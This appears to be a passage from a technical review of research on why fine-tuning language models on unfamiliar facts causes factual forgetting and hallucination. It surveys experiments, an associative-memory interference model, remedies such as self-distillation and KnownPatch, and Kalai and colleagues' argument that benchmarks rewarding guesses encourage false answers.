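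The team then tested real language models. One experiment, PopQA-Controlled, used questions about countries, sports and occupations. For training, the team kept only questions whose answer was the most common of its kind (the USA, soccer or actor) and split them into halves by the popularity of their subjects. Chrysler (USA) and Vanessa Angel were in the more popular half, and a place called Robinson (USA) and Edwin Wallock were in the less popular one. Both halves had the same three answers and the same kinds of question, so they differed mainly in how well known the subjects were. All the test questions had other answers, so a model that repeated "actor" would score zero.

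The model tuned on popular subjects answered 44.5% of the test questions correctly, and the model tuned on obscure subjects answered 37.4%. The base model, given no solved examples, answered 20.1%. Tuning on obscure facts therefore still helped the model answer in this format, though less than tuning on popular facts did. The 7-point gap between the tuned models does not show that tuning on obscure facts made the model worse than it was before. The design also suits the theory unusually well, since every training answer was the most common one for its question.

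When the answers were more varied, the popular half's advantage was about 6 points on the full PopQA set and 4 points on EntityQuestions. For MMLU history questions, the team ranked the training examples by Kang and colleagues' unfamiliarity score instead of by popularity. The scores below are from Ghosal and colleagues' tests of two base models.

| Training examples | Llama 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
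| Most familiar | 61.4% | 68.7% |
| All | 58.8% | 67.4% |
| Least familiar | 55.6% | 59.4% |

Adding the less familiar examples to the familiar ones lowered accuracy in both models, even though it gave them more training data. The history result is better evidence that less familiar examples lower accuracy than that they teach models to ignore the name in the question, because the answers are letters and many exam questions have no single name to ignore.

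On PopQA and EntityQuestions, training on a random half of the data worked almost as well as training on the popular half and much better than training on the obscure half. This fits the prediction that well-stored facts counteract the damage. The gap remained even though the learning rate and stopping point were tuned separately for each training set.

### Which test questions suffer

In PopQA-Controlled, the model trained on popular subjects and the one trained on obscure subjects did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions. The gap between them widened as Ghosal and colleagues included less popular questions. Training on obscure people did the most harm on questions about other obscure people, as the theory predicts for facts with low salience. If a model simply did best on questions like its training examples, this training should have been an advantage on those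 questions.

Gekhman and colleagues' results fit this prediction less well, because the best-known facts were not especially safe in their experiment. Between early stopping and the fiftieth epoch, their model trained on Unknown facts lost about 42% of its correct answers to HighlyKnown questions but only 31% of those to MaybeKnown questions. However, their categories do not measure popularity directly, and 50 epochs may create such a large imbalance that even strongly stored facts fail.

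Attention in the real models shifted in the predicted direction. In Llama 7B, the model tuned on popular subjects gave noticeably more attention to the name's tokens than the model tuned on obscure subjects, in all but the first few layers. This is a correlation, so the lower attention might cause the errors, or both might result from some other change in the model.

### Invented people with known and unknown lives

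Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested the account more closely by controlling exactly what the model knew. Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, gives a birth year, death year, major and university for each of 3,000 invented people. For example, Darreus Hsiao was born in 1974, died in 2017 and studied dentistry at Zhejiang University.

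The team worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, in three steps:

1. They continued its pre-training on biographies of 2,000 of the people, in up to 50 wordings each, and left out the other 1,000.
2. They fine-tuned a baseline model on questions about 1,000 of the people it had read about. They also fine-tuned four variants, each of which replaced one type of fact with the same type of fact about the people it had not read about. One variant, for instance, learned the birth years of unknown people but the death years, majors and universities of known ones.
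3. They tested all the models on the remaining 1,000 people from the biographies, who did not appear in the fine-tuning data.

Every test question was about a fact from the continued pre-training, so the tests measure the loss or suppression of knowledge, not how often the model invents answers about people who were not in its training data. The team also tested the models on real-world questions from EntityQuestions.

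| Type of fact learned about unknown people | Accuracy on that type, baseline → variant | Accuracy on real-world questions (baseline 19.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% → 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% → 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Major | 51.9% → 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% → 17.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy fell by more than half on the affected type in every variant, but by only 1.5 points on average on the other three types. Dang and colleagues think known facts in the training data protected those types. Accuracy fell more on the real-world questions, which had no such protection.

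The real-world scores call for some caution, however. The team chose these questions from the HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown categories, yet even the baseline, trained only on known people, answered just a fifth of them correctly. Most of the errors on real-world questions must therefore have another cause, such as the narrow training or a difference in how the questions were worded.

The main result also holds for larger models. After one epoch, Qwen3-8B had lost 81% of its baseline accuracy on the affected type and Qwen2.5-32B had lost 74%. With real facts from EntityQuestions instead of facts about invented people, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 37%.

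The small model lost about half of its accuracy on the affected type whether it trained for 1, 3, 5 or 20 epochs, although it had learned only about half of the unknown training facts after 3 epochs and nearly all of them after 20. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the damage grew as the model memorised the unknown facts. A quick shift in attention could explain damage that appears before memorisation is complete, but it does not explain why the two experiments differ.

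### When a whole type of fact is new

Dang and colleagues next varied the share of unknown people within one type of fact, from 5% to 100%. When they kept the known examples of that type alongside the unknown ones, accuracy fell slowly at first, and sharply only once unknown examples dominated. When they deleted the known examples, accuracy fell much faster, and even a small number of unknown facts lowered it substantially.

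This is what the theory predicts, since updates from known facts would otherwise restore attention to the name. It suggests that the overall share of unfamiliar facts in a training set poorly predicts the harm. A set could be 95% familiar and still reduce accuracy on one kind of question if all its examples of that kind were unfamiliar. But deleting the known examples also gave the model less practice at answering that kind of question. Training on equally small sets of known facts would show how much of the fall in accuracy came from the lack of practice.

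### Does lower attention cause the errors?

As the share of unknown people rose, the model gave less attention to the name in the question. Dang and colleagues measured this attention as the model wrote the first token of the fact, and averaged it over the middle and later layers, where attention to names is highest. Both attention and accuracy fell faster when they deleted the known examples.

To test whether the shift in attention causes the errors, they repeated the training with a penalty for changing the outputs of the attention layers. The model made far fewer errors on the affected type of fact and on real-world questions. They conclude that changes in attention are a key contributor to the errors.

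On the real-world questions, attention to names fell further with the penalty than without it, yet accuracy improved, which doesn't fit this view neatly. Dang and colleagues point out that training on known facts normally raises attention to names, and that the penalty also prevents this rise. When they applied the penalty to a model trained only on known facts, its attention to names fell by 9.2% and its accuracy by 3.7%. The prevented rise explains the lower attention on the real-world questions, but not why accuracy improved.

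Besides protecting attention to names, the penalty restricts everything that the attention layers pass on to the rest of the network. It might therefore reduce the interference between similar facts that *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* treats as the main cause of factual forgetting. Training only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers is a more direct way to locate the damage. The experiment shows that limiting changes in the attention layers protects stored knowledge, but the role of the name itself is less certain.

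### Ending with known facts

If training on known facts raises attention to names, ending the training with a few such facts might repair the damage. Dang and colleagues call this method KnownPatch. They trained a model first on examples about unknown people and then on examples about known people, which made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the total. For comparison, they trained another model on the same examples in random order.

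With 20% known examples at the end, the model was nearly as accurate on the invented people as a model trained only on known people, and slightly more accurate on real-world questions. The model trained in random order did worse on both. Even 5% at the end was substantially better than random order. Attention to names recovered along with accuracy.

The method also helped with types of fact that were missing from the final examples. When the known examples covered birth years, death years and majors, for instance, the model became better at recalling universities too. This quick recovery suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the model, but separate tests are needed to determine whether suppressed facts remain stored.

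KnownPatch does not clearly favour the suppression account over the behaviour account, because a model that had learned to guess during training on unknown people could learn from the final examples to use its knowledge again. The two accounts may describe the same change, since ignoring the name is one way to guess. They differ more clearly on questions about people who were absent from the model's training data. In those cases, more attention to the name can't supply the missing fact, so only a tendency to refuse would prevent a false answer.

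### Spread through shared wording

In the one-layer model, damage spreads to every subject asked about in the same form but not to other forms of question, because each form has its own token. Real questions share many of their words, so the damage might spread from one form to another wherever the wording overlaps. Dang and colleagues tested this with 12 tasks that require some reasoning about the invented people, such as working out which of two people died first. They trained a model on unknown people in one task and then measured its accuracy on reworded versions of that task and on other tasks. For the question "Who died first, Hakam Cheng or Graicyn Xian?", the versions included:

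- similar words and the same meaning: "Hakam Cheng or Graicyn Xian, who died first?"
- similar words and a different meaning: "Who died later, Hakam Cheng or Graicyn Xian?"
- different words and the same meaning: a request to identify which individual "died at an earlier date".

The table gives the average results over the 12 tasks. The fall in accuracy is relative to a model trained on known people.

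| Test question | Share of words in common | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 1.00 | 25.6% |
| Similar words, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.8% |
| Similar words, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.6% |
| Different words, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.7% |
| Different words, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.9% |

The damage was more than twice as large for a question with the opposite meaning but nearly the same words as for a paraphrase in new words. This is good evidence that the damage depends more on the question's wording than on its meaning, as one would expect if the model has learned to attend to the wording around the name.

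Dang and colleagues also found that training on unknown people in a reasoning task hurt simple factual questions more than it hurt other reasoning tasks, and they attribute this to shared wording too. That evidence is much noisier. Accuracy on simple questions about majors ranged from 15.7% to 35.5% across the 12 models, compared with 29.7% for the baseline. The highest score came from a model that had learned about the universities of unknown people, and one of the lowest from a model that had learned about their birth years, though neither topic has an obvious connection with majors.

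If damage spreads mainly through shared wording, suppression should do more harm to unseen tasks that are worded like the training questions. Suppression could then explain why Gekhman and colleagues' models got worse at new kinds of short question, which resemble the training questions in form. It explains less well why cutting uncertain claims from Wu and colleagues' training answers made biographies more precise, since a request for a biography probably shares little wording with the training questions.

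## The view that new facts interfere with stored ones

A language model keeps all its facts in the same parameters, so an update that teaches it where one town is can change its answer about another. On this view, such interference is the main cause of factual forgetting, and the risk is greatest when the new fact resembles the old one. Guy Kaplan, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues argue this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, where they use "hallucination" to mean only factual forgetting.

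### Accuracy falls as new facts arrive

Kaplan and colleagues started with a simpler version of Gekhman's experiment on unknown facts. They used SLiCK to sort questions by how well a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, knew the answers, then trained the model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. The facts were of four kinds, including which country a place is in and what language a work is in. The researchers tested the model on other HighlyKnown facts of the same kinds.

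In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the test questions peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned nearly all of them. When the team trained on known facts only, accuracy stayed level and finished at 96%. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ended at about 85% with the mixed training set and 95% to 97% with known facts only.

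The small model lost more accuracy on facts that it only partly knew. Its accuracy on MaybeKnown questions fell from about 64% to 43%. This differs from Gekhman's earlier experiment, in which accuracy fell at least as much on the best-known facts as on the MaybeKnown ones.

Leaving out the Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions, from about 15% before tuning to 4% or 5% after training on known facts alone. After training on the mixture, accuracy was about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising only easy recall may make hard-to-recall facts even less accessible.

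### Invented places with real-sounding names

To find out whether resemblance matters, the team taught the model which countries some invented places were in. They formed some names from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and used random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" for comparison. They assigned each place a real country at random and always worded the question the same way.

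The model learned all the invented facts in every run. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million facts about name-like places, and by 0 to 4 points after it learned facts about codes, whether a thousand or a million. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented country names or codes made little difference. At a million facts, the loss was still 38 to 41 points for name-like places and 4 points for codes.

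They also made two intermediate kinds of place name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like one with random characters. They measured how closely the base model's internal representations of the places resembled those of real cities using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The table shows the results for 10,000 invented facts.

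| Invented places | Average similarity to real cities before tuning | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The similarity existed before fine-tuning, so the damage can't have caused it. This is good evidence that similarity matters, at least for questions about which country a place is in. The size of the loss here is a poor guide to the loss from ordinary instruction tuning, where thousands of new facts would rarely all answer the same question.

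The small loss from a million codes also suggests that the model had not run out of room, though other models might. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pre-trained tiny models on English and Spanish text and then tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for forgetting. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, while one pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not. The study measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they recalled facts, but a small model with very long pre-training may well forget facts for lack of room.

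### How one update reaches another fact

Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect of resemblance with an associative memory, a simple model of how a network could store pairs of things. Each subject *x* has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents it inside the network, and each answer *y* has an output vector $u_y$. The memory is a matrix that adds up the products of the stored pairs, where $a(x)$ is the stored answer for *x*:

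$$W=\sum_x u_{a(x)}k_x^\top$$

When someone asks about *x*, each possible answer gets the score $s_y(x)=u_y^\top W k_x$, and the highest score wins.

Now suppose that the model trains on a new subject *j* with the answer $a_j$. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to an answer's score is the probability $p_y$ that the model gives it, minus 1 if the answer is correct. One update with learning rate η therefore changes the memory by

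$$\Delta W=\eta\,(u_{a_j}-\bar u_j)\,k_j^\top,\qquad \bar u_j=\sum_y p_y(j)\,u_y$$

The term in brackets is the correct answer's vector minus the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. It shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer.

The same update changes the scores for a subject *h* that the model already knew:

$$u_y^\top\Delta W k_h=\eta\;u_y^\top(u_{a_j}-\bar u_j)\;\left(k_j^\top k_h\right)$$

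The product $k_j^\top k_h$ is the overlap between the two keys, and it equals their cosine similarity if both have length 1. The rest of the expression depends only on the new fact and the answer *y*. So the new fact disturbs each old one in proportion to the overlap between their subjects' keys, and has no effect if the keys are at right angles.

For example, suppose that a model can answer only Italy or Greece and has stored one fact, that Milan is in Italy. For Milan, Italy scores 2 and Greece scores 0. The model must now learn that Bergadena is in Greece, and Bergadena's key overlaps with Milan's by 0.7. Before training, Bergadena therefore gets 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points for Italy and 0 for Greece, which gives Italy a probability of about 80%.

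Suppose the learning rate is 1 and the two answer vectors are perpendicular, each with length 1. The first update raises Bergadena's score for Greece by 0.8 and lowers its score for Italy by 0.8, which puts Greece ahead by 0.2. Milan's scores change by 0.7 times as much, so Italy's lead there falls from 2 to 0.9. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for a code whose overlap with Milan is only 0.1.

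| Updates | Greece's lead for Bergadena | Italy's lead for Milan | Greece's lead for the code | Italy's lead for Milan after learning the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.4 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | −0.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

After three updates on Bergadena, the model places Milan in Greece. Its answer about Bergadena was already correct after one update, but further training kept raising its confidence in that answer and made it less accurate about Milan. Learning the code barely affects its accuracy about Milan.

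With many new facts, some of the disturbances cancel out. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the chance of forgetting *h* is roughly

$$P(\text{forget }h)\approx g\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right),\qquad S_h=\sum_j (k_j^\top k_h)^2$$

Here $m_h$ is the correct answer's lead before tuning, *d* is the number of dimensions in the vectors, and *g* is a decreasing function. Forgetting therefore becomes more likely with more new facts, more overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely when the correct answer had a larger lead before tuning. This pattern fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts.

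### Where the formula falls short

Kaplan and colleagues say their formula predicts only which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much. But if the overlap is the cosine similarity they measured, the formula gets one comparison wrong. For a million codes, $S_h$ is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places it is at most 10,000, because a squared similarity can't exceed 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the codes, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10 for the name-like places.

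This may be because the model represents all the places as the subject of the same question, which makes their representations partly similar. If the new answers are spread over many countries, the training updates that act through this shared part should mostly cancel, so that only the similarity between particular names interferes with stored facts.

The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed, but they did not. In a middle layer, the representations of real places moved by about 0.11 on average (1 minus the cosine similarity) when the model learned 10,000 name-like places, compared with 0.05 when it learned codes. Some of the forgetting may come from these movements as well as from changes to the stored answers.

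### Hidden facts and eroded facts

When all the new answers are of a similar kind, the pushes through the shared part don't cancel. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, using a small transformer pre-trained on two groups of invented people. They split the possible hometowns, employers and other answers in half, with one half for each group. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's half.

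Recall of the first group collapsed before the model had learned much about the new people. As the model learned the new facts, recall partly recovered and then slowly declined, although the first group never reappeared in the training data. When the new answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly, without the initial collapse.

In this experiment, training on each new fact shifts probability towards the same half of the answers, which moves the representations of all the old facts in the same direction. The model can no longer retrieve the facts about the first group, but their representations still differ from one another. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

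They trace the recovery to normalisation layers, which keep the overall size of a representation fixed. A large common shift therefore leaves less room for what is specific to each person. This helps early in training, because the model's specific guesses about new people are wrong. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift leaves less room for them too, and training reverses the shift.

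In OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained language model, recall of old facts also collapsed and then recovered when the new facts paired invented people with random answers. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. Palit and colleagues think this is because the type of product narrows down the likely manufacturers, for example to carmakers if it is a car, so the common shift stays useful. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored recall of most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

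The products resemble real instruction data more than the random pairings do, so much of the forgetting in practice may be a loss of access. But the experiment used one small model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

Some apparent forgetting is only a change in how the model writes its answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions with explanations, and its exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%. They examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before tuning and incorrectly afterwards. In 77% of cases, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format, and a prompt with four solved examples recovered 90% of the lost answers. Format can't easily explain the losses that Kaplan and colleagues found, because accuracy did not fall when they trained on known facts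 in the same format.

### Confident answers about strangers

In the Milan example, the model assigned an 80% probability to Bergadena being in Italy before it had learned anything about Bergadena. Overlap could therefore explain both forgetting and some invented answers.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed false confidence of this kind. They pre-trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies of 64,000 invented people and tested it on others who were not in the training data. At first, it gave each university or employer a probability equal to its share of the population, which is the best guess without information about the individual. As soon as it began to learn facts about individuals, it also made confident, wrong predictions about the unseen people, though with less confidence than for people in the training data. So models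 can invent facts before any instruction tuning, as Gao argued. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the false confidence may get worse as a model stores more names and their representations become harder to tell apart, but they did not test this.

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people. Its recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred updates, when it had still learned very little about the new ones. The model's attention patterns barely changed, and a small network without attention layers behaved much the same. The researchers therefore think the damage is mainly in the feed-forward layers.

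No such collapse occurred when they fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared only rarely in its pre-training data. Their settings imply that each of these people had appeared in about 11 biographies, versus about 89 for the more common people. Accuracy on the rare people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. Tuning on thinly covered facts can evidently strengthen them, and the sudden damage in this experiment came from tuning on people entirely new to the model.

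### Leaks into unrelated answers

A model can also apply a new fact where it doesn't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted single texts into the training data while tuning models on ordinary instructions or continuing their pre-training. One text associates the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model also suggested vermilion as a colour for polluted water, sand and human skin.

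Sun and colleagues call this priming. They measured it as the factor by which the keyword's probability rises in unrelated sentences on the same theme, and repeated the experiment with 1,320 texts. The best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability before training. Priming was common when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and rare otherwise. The pattern was already clear after three exposures to a text. Priming was much weaker across themes, for example when the team taught the model a colour and then asked about countries.

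This looks like interference between similar questions, but Sun and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism. Their measure also exaggerates the practical harm, because a word can become a hundred times more probable and still be very unlikely. Many of the texts were deliberately absurd, whereas the surprising facts in a good instruction answer are true.

They found two ways to reduce priming:

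- Rewriting a text so that it leads up to the surprising word, for instance by mentioning a bright red-orange before vermilion, cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama models.
- Discarding the largest 8% of the parameter changes cut it by 96% in PaLM 2, and the model still learned the text.

The second result resembles Palit and colleagues' finding that removing the strongest direction of each update restores old facts. In both cases, the largest changes seem to cause much of the damage to old facts while contributing less to learning the new one.

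### Learning new facts without losing old ones

The most obvious remedy is replay, which mixes old material into the new training data. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, replaying biographies of people the model had already learned about did not prevent the initial collapse, but it helped the model recover and reduced the final loss. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that replay greatly reduces forgetting, while *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) reports that it is not enough when the later training data also consist of facts.

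Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation instead, which penalises a model for moving away from its own earlier predictions. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as the "teacher". They then trained the model on the full mixture with the loss

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,P_{\text{model}})$$

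The first term rewards the model for giving the training answers. The second measures how far its probabilities have moved from the teacher's on the same examples, and λ sets the weight of this second term. The table compares the result with those of other methods on the original mixture of 16,000 facts.

| Training method | Accuracy on held-out known facts | Unknown facts learned |
|---|---|---|
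| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Penalty on changes to important parameters | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 78.2% | 94.1% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |

Self-distillation prevented most of the forgetting and reduced learning only slightly. Preserving the teacher's probabilities for its 76 most likely tokens at each position was enough to get this result, while preserving them for 76 random tokens had no effect. Kaplan and colleagues argue that methods which limit changes to the parameters do worse than self-distillation because they limit changes without regard to which stored facts will be affected.

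The method requires a set of known facts to prepare the teacher, which must then run alongside the model during training. With the untuned base model as the teacher, the model learned new facts more slowly and kept fewer old ones. A larger λ also slowed learning. Because the penalty preserves the teacher's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, there is little reason to expect it to reduce invented answers about subjects the model never knew.

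A similar penalty can work with text unrelated to the new task. Chen and colleagues kept their medical model's predictions on Wikipedia passages close to the base model's, which raised its TriviaQA score from 44% to 52%. Simply training it on the same passages lowered the score to 33%. Marek and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting with passages the model wrote itself, an approach that helps developers who don't have the original pre-training data.

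Training only the attention layers is simpler, but the model then learns almost none of the new facts. That is acceptable if the aim is to teach a style or a task. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, however, training all the attention parameters still caused forgetting, so the team had to train only one of the matrices in each attention layer.

Training only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as standard fine-tuning, so the damage can occur without any change to the attention parameters. Attention may still have shifted away from the name in the question, because it also depends on the output of the feed-forward layers.

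### A test on ordinary instruction data

Kaplan and colleagues also tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They had a larger model pick out examples that contained facts and write short questions about those facts. They measured forgetting on 229 held-back questions that SLiCK had labelled HighlyKnown. To measure response quality, they had the larger model compare the tuned model's responses to 200 other instructions with reference answers.

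| Model | Factual accuracy after 5 epochs | Response preferred over the reference, after 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before tuning | 0.820 | 38.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.795 | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 0.852 | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 0.860 | 47.2% |

With standard fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 0.869 after three epochs, the highest level in any run, and then fell. Both remedies ended close to that peak. Training only the attention layers seems to have lowered response quality somewhat, but three evaluations of the same base model differed by up to 2 points, so small differences in that column mean little.

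The factual differences are small too. The base model answered about 188 of the 229 questions correctly, and the standard model answered 199 at its peak and 182 at the end. The net loss of 6 answers from the base model could be chance. The fall of 17 from the peak is larger, but the peak is the best result from all the runs, and measuring from it tends to exaggerate a decline. A developer who stopped after three epochs would have seen factual accuracy improve. The team also did not train a model on Alpaca without the unfamiliar facts, so the later decline could have come from another effect of continued training.

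## The view that pre-training gaps and rewards for guessing matter more

Models give some false answers before any fine-tuning. The base model in Gekhman's first experiment already placed Benedict in Louisiana or Texas, and leaving unfamiliar facts out of the tuning data would not have taught it the right answer. According to the incentives account, most errors come from pre-training gaps like this one, and they survive later training because developers judge models mainly by tests on which a guess scores better than "I don't know".

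Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. A revised version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

### From judging statements to producing them

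On pre-training, Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that is bad at judging whether statements are true must also produce false statements, provided that its probabilities match the text it learned from.

Let *V* be the set of plausible true statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones. Half of the judging test consists of statements drawn from the same source as the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half consists of random false statements from *E*. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. If $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of statements it misjudges, the probability that it generates a false statement is

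$$\text{err}\;\geq\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the text.

Suppose people write equally often about the birthdays of 1,000 people. A model has learned 800 of these birthdays, but its training text happened to leave out the other 200. The model gives statements about those 200 birthdays the right total probability, 20%, but has to spread each person's share evenly over 365 dates.

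There are 364,000 false statements, so the model accepts a statement if its probability is above 1 in 364,000. Each statement about the 200 people has a probability of 1 in 365,000, so the model rejects them all, including the 200 true ones. These true statements make up a fifth of the true half of the test, or a tenth of the whole. δ is zero because the 800 known birthdays make up 80% of both the text and the model's output. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.1 − 1,000/364,000, or 19.7%. The actual error rate is 19.9%, because the model writes about one of the 200 people a fifth of the time and gets the date wrong in 364 cases out of 365.

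The model could avoid these errors by writing only about the 800 people whose birthdays it has learned. This would make δ 0.2 and push the bound below zero. But the model would then be worse at predicting the text, which pre-training penalizes. If a model gives too little total probability to the statements it accepts, scaling those probabilities up lowers its training loss, so training tends to remove the mismatch.

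Later training does not have to preserve this match, so Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

### The bound from facts seen once

Nobody knows how many facts the training text left out, but Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, estimate the number with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The probability that the next item will be new is close to the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. If 20 out of 100 birthday notices are about people who appear only once, about 20% of further notices will be about people not in the sample.

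The facts seen once only indicate how much is missing from the training data. A model could memorise all of them and still make errors at this rate, because the errors concern facts it never saw.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers text that a model writes without a prompt. The 2025 version extends it to questions, and to training text that sometimes says "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

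$$\text{err}\;\geq\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples, sr is the share of them whose question appears only once with an answer, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. Suppose the training data includes a billion birthday examples, and a fifth of them concern people who appear only once. With 364 wrong dates per person and no miscalibration, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.005, so the model must answer about 19% of birthday questions falsely. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate within a fraction of a percentage point of 20%, so the bound can't be much higher.

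These results rest on strong assumptions:

- The training examples are true, and are independent draws from the same source as the questions.
- Each question has one correct answer, which is random, so no other fact offers a clue to it.
- In the 2023 version, each document contains at most one such fact, false statements far outnumber true ones, and no unseen statement is much more likely than the others.

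The first assumption is partly harmless, because errors in the training text would only add to the model's own. The second is more restrictive, because a person's name or language often gives some clue to where they were born. The third also matters. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough, unless one also assumes that all unseen statements have the same expected probability.

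Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this on very simple models that predict each word from the one before, using facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows this smaller rise because miscalibration also increased.

The theorem barely applies to facts that pre-training covered thinly but more than once. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get such facts wrong. Their example is references to publications, which models are notorious for inventing even though real ones usually appear several times, on authors' web pages and in other articles. They suggest that limited capacity may be the cause. The citation of Klämbt in LIMA is probably such a case. A model may gradually forget a fact between its three or five mentions,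 as Chang and colleagues found, so real base models probably make many more errors than the bound requires.

### Why a guess scores better than an admission

The second half of the account is about what happens after pre-training. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average by answering and none by declining. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than declining.

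Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten influential benchmarks in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score that response lower than one containing some false statements.

They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered the questions once as written and once with an instruction to make its best guess.

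| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini on the plain questions, although o4-mini gave almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini's answers when told to guess show that it knew at least as much. Fewer than one in ten of its extra answers were correct, so it had mostly been right to decline. Models with similar knowledge can evidently differ greatly in how often they state something false, so pre-training gaps alone do not determine the error rate.

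### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and the expected score is *p* − 9(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 9. Answering therefore pays only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

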